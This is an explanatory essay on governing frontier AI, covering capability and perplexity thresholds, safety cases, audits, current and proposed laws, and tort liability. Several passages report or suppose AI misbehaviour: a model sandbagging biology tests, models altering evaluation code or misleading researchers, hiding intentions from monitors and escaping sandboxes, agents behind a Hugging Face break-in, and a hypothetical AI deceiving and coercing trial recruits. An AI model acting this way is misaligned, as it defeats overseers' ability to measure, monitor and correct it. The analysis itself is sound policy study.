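Tests of ability measure something closer to the danger itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level, and Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Once OpenAI determined that Astra models might be at the Critical level, it required its strictest security for all work with them and left a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until they met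 the new standard.

Developers do most of the measuring, often with help from outside testers, and their results sometimes differ. thezvi writes that OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is speculation, but it is hard to rule out because OpenAI's own monitors cannot reliably detect such behaviour. Since a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, a high score is stronger evidence that it has the ability than a low score is that it lacks it.

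Capability tests also come late. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. Testers can miss an ability that they don't think to look for.

### How well a model predicts text

Pachocki's essay proposes a measure that does not depend on choosing the right abilities to test. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity L is

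L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score 0. If the logarithm is natural, e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token. The table applies this formula to scores on OpenAI's internal code.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
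| OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would account for more efficient training, because a better method lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no more compute. The limit would work the same way whether people or AI systems found the method.

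Perplexity scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because the laboratories train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 on tokens averaging four bytes, and another has 0.95 on tokens averaging five. The second predicts the text better despite its higher score, because dividing each score by the token length and by ln 2 gives 0.289 bits per byte for the first and 0.274 for the second. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could publish a directly comparable score only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Even with a common unit, developers would need a shared test text that favours none of them.

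Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses abilities from outside pretraining. Written reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 might have permitted all the progress in reasoning over that period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Nobody knows the lowest possible score for a given text. As models approach it, smaller changes in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability.

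Developers now aim for low perplexity scores, but a limit would also give them a reason to seek high ones, for instance by choosing training data unlike the test text. Someone independent of the developer would therefore need to calculate the score. Pachocki has set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

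### The share of AI research done by AI

To target recursive self-improvement, a rule could also apply once AI systems do more than a certain share of a developer's research. Only the developer has the records needed to measure that share, and the result depends on which work the developer counts. If AI systems write 90 percent of the code while people choose every experiment, the developer could report 90 percent by counting code or zero by counting choices of experiment.

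Pachocki objects that an overall share misses the most important part, because a few AI-made discoveries about pretraining could speed up progress more than automating a great deal of routine work. He attributes OpenAI's rapid gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

OpenAI's own threshold for AI self-improvement is based on what a model could do, rather than how much research it does. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the High level. The tests include finding out why real experiments failed and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. A regulator would want to measure both capability and use, because a developer can leave a capable model idle or give a great deal of research to a weaker one.

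Heavy use of AI in research can also make the other measures less reliable. thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. The more of this work AI systems do, the less an outsider can rely on a developer's tests of the next system, unless people or independent tools have checked those tests.

### Safety cases and audits

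A safety case requires the developer to argue from evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several such arguments, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, and that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The inability argument is the easiest to support with ordinary capability tests, but it fails once the system crosses a serious capability threshold. The developer must then show that its controls work or that the system is aligned.

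OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation, "because we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The reviewers work for the company, and the safety committee of its foundation's board may oversee their decisions. A law could require outside reviewers, who would have less reason to accept a weak argument.

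OpenAI's approach uses several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. If three layers each fail independently in 10 percent of dangerous situations, all three fail in 0.1 percent. But a model that hides its intentions from a monitor may also pass its alignment tests dishonestly and look for a way out of its sandbox. If the layers always fail together, the combined failure rate is 10 percent. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on how the layers could fail together, because testing each layer separately does not reveal this.

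A process audit examines what the developer did rather than what the model is like. Auditors can check whether monitors covered every training run, whether training rewarded cheating and whether managers acted on warnings. They could also check whether a developer trained a model on grades for its chain of thought, which can teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought, and an auditor with access to the training records could check this.

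A model's design deserves similar attention. Fortune (2026) described experts' alarm at Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which repeat some internal computation before producing a token. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in ways no person could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping the chain of thought monitorable. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, so a rule against looped transformers might not have prevented the decline in monitorability.

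To judge a developer's process, auditors need to see internal records and unreleased systems, which ordinary outside testers cannot. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025, for example, they tested only models already available to the public. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, might be able to get the access auditors need. Even then, an audit can reveal negligence but cannot certify alignment. Nobody knows a training process that reliably produces alignment, so a careful developer can follow every agreed step and still build an unaligned system.

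### What a law requiring alignment would need

Alignment research would first have to supply a test with a known detection rate, d. Researchers can train models to have hidden bad aims and then count how many the test catches. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent, it would have to catch 29 out of 29, because a test with a true rate of 90 percent would catch all 29 only about 5 percent of the time. It is harder to show that these artificial cases resemble the unaligned systems that ordinary training produces.

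A test of alignment would also have to work on a model that knows about the test. Observing behaviour may never be enough for this, which is one reason to study a model's internal computations. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read these computations as a possible alternative to monitoring written reasoning. A test based on these computations would still have to remain reliable under repeated use. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it did not state the limit when it released Astra.

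False alarms matter too. Suppose 2 percent of systems are unaligned, and a test catches 90 percent of them but also fails 5 percent of aligned systems. Almost three quarters of the systems it stops would then be aligned, and developers would have good grounds to challenge its results in court. An outside laboratory would also need to be able to repeat the test on any developer's model and get the same result. Lawmakers could then set a maximum acceptable chance that a system which passes is unaligned, although calculating that chance would still require an estimate of how likely the system was to be unaligned before the test.

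## Laws on training and releasing frontier models

Laws on frontier models differ most in whether a developer may proceed when nobody can show whether a system is aligned. Some let the developer go ahead unless an authority finds a danger, while others require it to wait for an authority's approval. Because no accepted test of alignment exists, the outcome may depend on this default more often than on evidence.

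Laws on training and releasing frontier models fall into four types, listed here from least to most strict. Disclosure laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents. Testing and audit laws require them to have their systems or safety work examined. Licensing laws forbid training or release without an authority's approval. Prohibitions ban some kinds of system altogether.

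### How each kind of law could stop an unaligned system

Disclosure alone doesn't prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But a developer that has to describe a model's dangers before release may notice some it would have overlooked, and its staff, customers and investors can object to what they read. Incident reports come after the damage, but they can lead to stricter rules for the next system. Much depends on the developer's good faith. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's law in addition to its own scaling policy, and he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

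Testing and audits take place once there is a model to test, usually shortly before release. The earlier calculation of the value of a compulsory test assumed that a failed test always stops the system. If developers are allowed to proceed despite a failure, and do so in a share r of cases, a test that catches a share d of unaligned systems stops only d(1 − r) of them. In the invented example of five projects, a test with d = 0.5 lowers the risk from 41 to 23 percent if developers never override a failure, but only to 32 percent if they override half of the failures.

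Licensing can apply before training begins, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose the evidence leaves a 17 percent chance that a system is unaligned, as in the earlier example of a test that the model can recognise. An official who had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it would probably fail, because the system is more likely to be aligned than not. If a licence required the chance to be below 1 percent, the official would refuse it on the same evidence. However, about 83 of every hundred systems refused on such evidence would have been aligned. An authority that decides before training has even less evidence, because it can examine the developer's plans, its security and how its previous model turned out, but not the system itself.

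A prohibition works only if developers can tell in advance that they would be breaking it. They know before training whether a run will exceed a compute limit, but they may discover a forbidden ability only later, when the weights already exist and someone can steal them.

### The laws in force

The table covers the European Union, two American states and China as of early December 2026, and includes the main US federal bill for comparison.

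| Law | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before release | Who can block | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will reach the threshold | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the weights | The Commission, on the EU market only | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; Commission's powers August 2026 |
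| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | None for the single model; large developers publish a safety framework | Publish a transparency report | Nobody | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
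| China, generative AI measures | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | None | Security assessment and filing of the algorithm | Regulators, by suspending the service | Suspension, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July version) | 10^26 FLOP; higher tiers by revenue and spending | None for the single model; large developers publish a safety framework | Publish a transparency report | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not passed |

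A hypothetical developer with a yearly revenue of $600 million plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at a steady rate over 100 days. The run would pass the European threshold on its fourth day and the American one on its 34th.

If the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows how large the training run will be. Before release it must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any risks that could affect the Union as a whole. Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate such models itself and fine their developers. If it finds a serious risk, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the act exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not order the developer to stop the training run.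 It could only warn that it might keep the model off the European market, which would matter little to a company that wanted the model for its own research.

California's SB 53 requires the developer to have already published a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval for the model at any stage, but it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.17 percent of this developer's yearly revenue.

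New York's RAISE Act requires much the same from January and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature dropped that clause from the final version.

Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws, with all three covering transparency, audits and incident reports. On that description, Illinois could question the developer but not halt its run, so none of the four jurisdictions has a frontier law that would let an authority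 stop this training run.

China controls release more tightly. A company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must first pass a security assessment and file its algorithm, which in practice works much like a licence to launch. The assessment mostly covers content that the state forbids and does little to test whether a model pursues its own goals. The rules also do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

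### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give an American official the power to suspend training. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. Every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Developers that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. In a third tier, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a Commerce Department licence and the right to see unredacted records at any time.

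The hypothetical developer would be in the second tier if it had spent enough, so no such assessor would examine its model. Developers that are assessed would choose and hire their own assessor, much as companies hire financial auditors. To discourage leniency, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) revokes an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives assessors a reason to report faults, but only a weak one if no clear failure ever comes to light.

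California legislators have also proposed rules on who checks AI systems. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill would have let an official stop a training run.

Federal assessors would judge a model's precautions adequate if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $5 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of disaster were below 4 percent. If the expected benefits were $1 trillion, it would pass at any chance below 20 percent. The standard therefore accepts more danger from the most useful systems, which are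 also likely to be the most capable. Applying it also requires a figure for the chance of disaster, which nobody knows how to calculate for an unaligned system.

Section 8, the bill's strongest provision, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. An assessor who discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

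This is an emergency measure, and by default the developer can go ahead. In the case of the 17 percent chance, the Secretary would have to convince a judge to stop the developer. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident. But the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, so an order to stop work on the model would have depended on showing what the model might do next.

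Two details of the bill's text could weaken its restraint on developers. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. A developer might argue that a model still in training does not yet qualify, which would exempt the hypothetical model for at least the first 33 days of its run. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though smaller runs will produce the same abilities as training methods become more efficient.

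Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, so one violation that continued throughout a 90-day order could cost $900 million. A top-tier developer has spent at least $10 billion, so this fine would be at most 9 percent of its spending. A company that expected to win the race might consider that affordable, but a wilful violation would also be a crime. The first safety frameworks and audits would be due a year after the bill became law, which would be March 2028 if it became law in March 2027.

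### Overriding state laws or setting a floor

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft that would have preempted state laws on how developers build models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

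The version introduced in July was narrower and would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors. On November 19 Trahan announced a change to what she calls floor preemption, which lets states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that nobody had yet released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not signed on to it.

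The change matters because most of the duties in these laws are still weak. If Congress set a ceiling at today's level and the danger grew, states could not respond within those three areas, and Congress might take years to act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His own frontier bill, which covered safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

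Companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, argued on the same panel that conflicting definitions and duties are hardest on small businesses. The group estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is little guide to what a few frontier developers would spend on filing reports in several states. The bill's supporters have a better argument about safety. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Scott Peters praised clear, uniform safety standards in place of "a fifty-state patchwork". A federal agency can also hire experts whom most states could not, and only the federal bill includes a power to suspend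 development.

A federal floor also creates a problem for the courts, because a state law may be stricter than the federal one in some respects and weaker in others. Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report an incident but requires no audit, while the federal law allows more time but requires an audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law is more protective. Comparing the laws duty by duty would keep both the state's deadline and the federal audit, but comparing them as a whole could discard the deadline.

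### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stronger bill on September 23. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

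What the bill would ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, in which the system must exceed human performance across most domains. Today's best models match people at many tasks, so they might already fall under the first wording but are less likely to fall under the second, and a prosecutor and a developer could disagree about whether a crime had occurred.

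Because both definitions depend on what a system can do, a developer might not know it had broken the ban until training was over. The new department would then supervise the system's destruction, which helps only if no copies exist elsewhere. The pause would temporarily avoid this problem by stopping training runs. After it ended, the department would have to identify dangerous projects before training began, and the summary does assign it to monitor frontier systems at every stage.

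One advantage of the ban over weaker laws is that a regulator would not need to know whether a particular superintelligent system was aligned, because no such system would be legal. For the same reason, a developer could not get an exemption by doing alignment research. If researchers found a reliable way to align such systems, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could use that method to build one. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad, without which a foreign project could continue.

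### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei moved towards supporting stronger laws during 2026. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) summarised his proposal as mandatory testing for four dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five principles. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely.

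Amodei's first three principles are risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. The assessments would take place before a model is trained, used internally, or released. The government could block models that fail. The fifth principle is close to licensing. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could stop the training or deployment of any model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards did not match its capabilities.

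The fourth and newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. People would study the new model during the wait. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* gives the proposed length as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

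The wait slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose AI systems cut the time between generations to 30 days, and each generation is needed to help build the next. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 120 days, so the developer completes three generations a year instead of twelve. If a generation takes 180 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to at most 270 days, and probably less, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. Even if building a model took no time, a developer could complete only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

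The rule limits the number of steps but not their size. Four very large steps in a year could take a developer from systems that people understand to systems that they do not. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI objects that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). A developer might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

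A 90-day study period also wouldn't be enough if the tests can't reveal what is wrong. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, think case-by-case regulation is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to the testing and audit principles, but a weaker one to the power to extend the wait, provided that the agency extends it whenever the evidence is unclear. An agency that did so would in effect be requiring a licence rather than only imposing a delay.

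Amodei's proposals would bind companies that disagree with him, unlike the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29. The Accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It has no legal force. If the auditor finds a fault, the company decides what to do about it, and companies that didn't sign have made no commitment under the Accord. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a similar arrangement, a June executive order that set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release.

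### Votes in Congress

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, starting in January. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can then veto the bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

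He has shown little willingness to sign a strong law. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September, although he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. A bill requiring audits and incident reports might still win Republican support, since Obernolte wrote one. A licence requirement or a ban would probably require another president or a much worse accident than the Hugging Face attack.

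Public opinion favours more regulation but is vague about which kind. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, and someone who objects to a data center's demand for power and water may have no opinion on training limits.

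### Whether leading companies write rules to shut out rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of designing a closed club, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. He adds that Amodei's plan for aligning AI doesn't cover how to align the officials who would control the off switch.

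Fixed costs give some weight to the charge that large companies support regulation to hinder smaller rivals. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 2 percent of a $1 billion budget but 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this effect, and a company like Argil would have no duties as a frontier developer unless it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Licensing is more open to abuse. An authority short of experts may rely on advice from the companies it supervises, and a slow approval hurts a newcomer more than a company that already has a model on sale. The companies' motives do not settle whether a rule is good, however, because even a self-interested rule could lower the risk. In the simple formula, fewer projects usually mean less danger.

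A different worry, based on lobbying records, is that the leading companies want weak rules for everyone. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but notes that Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have displaced certain state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Such a bill would help a company that wanted few restrictions on itself but would be of little use to one trying to burden its smaller rivals.

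Anthropic argues that its proposals would restrict Anthropic first. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has faced accusations of regulatory capture for years because it asked for regulation. His November outline also gives up two things that an industry usually wants from a federal law, since states could go further in most areas and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act partly answers Le Pogam's point about officials, because its emergency orders expire, need written reasons and go before a court.

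These replies concern Amodei's writing rather than Anthropic's actions, which are the subject of Bullock's complaint. Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone draft the strong federal bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

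## Liability and insurance

Tort law lets people sue for compensation when others harm them. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its AI system does has a financial reason to take more precautions or delay a release, even if no official has told it to. Licensing requires an authority to judge which systems are safe enough to build, whereas liability leaves that judgement to the developer, who knows the most about the system.

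Suppose a developer has run all the usual safety tests, and releasing its system today would carry a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for an expected damage of $100 million. Two more months of safety work would cost $60 million and cut the chance to 0.2 percent, lowering the expected damage to $20 million. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would wait, because the safety work and the remaining expected damage total only $80 million. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that such liability also rewards developers for inventing precautions that regulators don't yet know about. That would be valuable for alignment, since nobody has a reliable method that a rule could prescribe.

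### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. American courts use negligence by default and apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

| What the claimant must show | Negligence | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities |
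|---|---|---|
| Cause | The developer's conduct and the model's behaviour led to the injury | The same |
| Foreseeability | The developer could have foreseen this kind of harm | The same |
| Lack of care | The developer omitted a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm | Nothing |
| Nature of the activity | Nothing | Building or running such systems is abnormally dangerous, and the harm came from that danger |

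Proving a lack of care is especially hard when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the developer to a driver who has hit someone. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, it would probably examine a developer's tests and safeguards, but not whether the developer should have built the system at all. In the example above, the developer had already run the usual tests, so under a negligence rule it would probably owe nothing and have little reason to spend the extra $60 million.

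*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that negligence liability may lead companies to avoid investigating or documenting risks, because claimants could later use the records against them. This is a serious drawback for preventing unaligned systems, since much of the evidence about them comes from developers' own tests. Legislators could require these investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks.

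Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove that a developer was careless, but they must still prove that its AI system caused the harm. Someone whose bank login is stolen by a criminal may never learn that an AI system was involved. Courts are also reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they usually don't apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Claimants might therefore do better against a developer whose agents escape during a test than against one whose finished product causes harm after release. They could also sue under product liability law, which in many states is stricter than negligence, but most courts that have considered the question have not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

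If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack, it could use OpenAI's own report to link the agents to the break-in. The holes in OpenAI's package server and the warning signs the company missed might show a lack of care. But the agents took only a limited amount of data, so any compensation might be too small to affect the decisions of a company of OpenAI's size.

Some critics think liability could reach too far. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* compares a model's maker to a man who sells water from a spring that gives people intelligence, and questions whether the seller should be liable for everything they do with it. The comparison fits misuse better than it fits an unaligned system, which may do harm that neither its maker nor its user wanted. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could suppress useful innovation, because developers would pay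 for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would have governments subsidise the benefits directly instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm.

### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay out more than it has. If a system has a chance p of causing harm H, and its developer is worth W, the developer's expected liability is at most

p × min(H, W)

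where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. Take a firm worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the firm can lose at most its own value, so its expected liability is $10 billion.

Suppose the firm could halve the chance of disaster for $20 billion. That would reduce the expected harm by $500 billion but the firm's expected liability by only $5 billion, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to spend the money. Reducing the damage from $100 trillion to $50 trillion would save the firm nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

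The chance and the harm are invented, but the firm's value is realistic. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, although the company warned in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even $10 billion may be too high an estimate of the firm's liability, because judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous or impossible to determine, and the worst outcomes may leave no courts or claimants.

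### Weil's proposal to punish near misses

Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster too large to insure.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to recruit people for a trial of a dangerous drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be split among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

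The award depends heavily on the jury's figure of 0.2 percent. If the jury had chosen 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and at 2 percent they would have been $20 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges and juries may lack the expertise even to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and that many of the experts who could advise them have close ties to the companies. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, and must do so before they have seen how the system fails. This is a good reply to those who prefer rules based on costs and benefits, but it is less convincing against licensing, because an authority can refuse a licence when the developer's evidence is weak without quantifying the danger.

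Existing law is another obstacle. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never occurred. Courts are also wary of punitive awards that greatly exceed compensatory damages, and in his example the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change the law.

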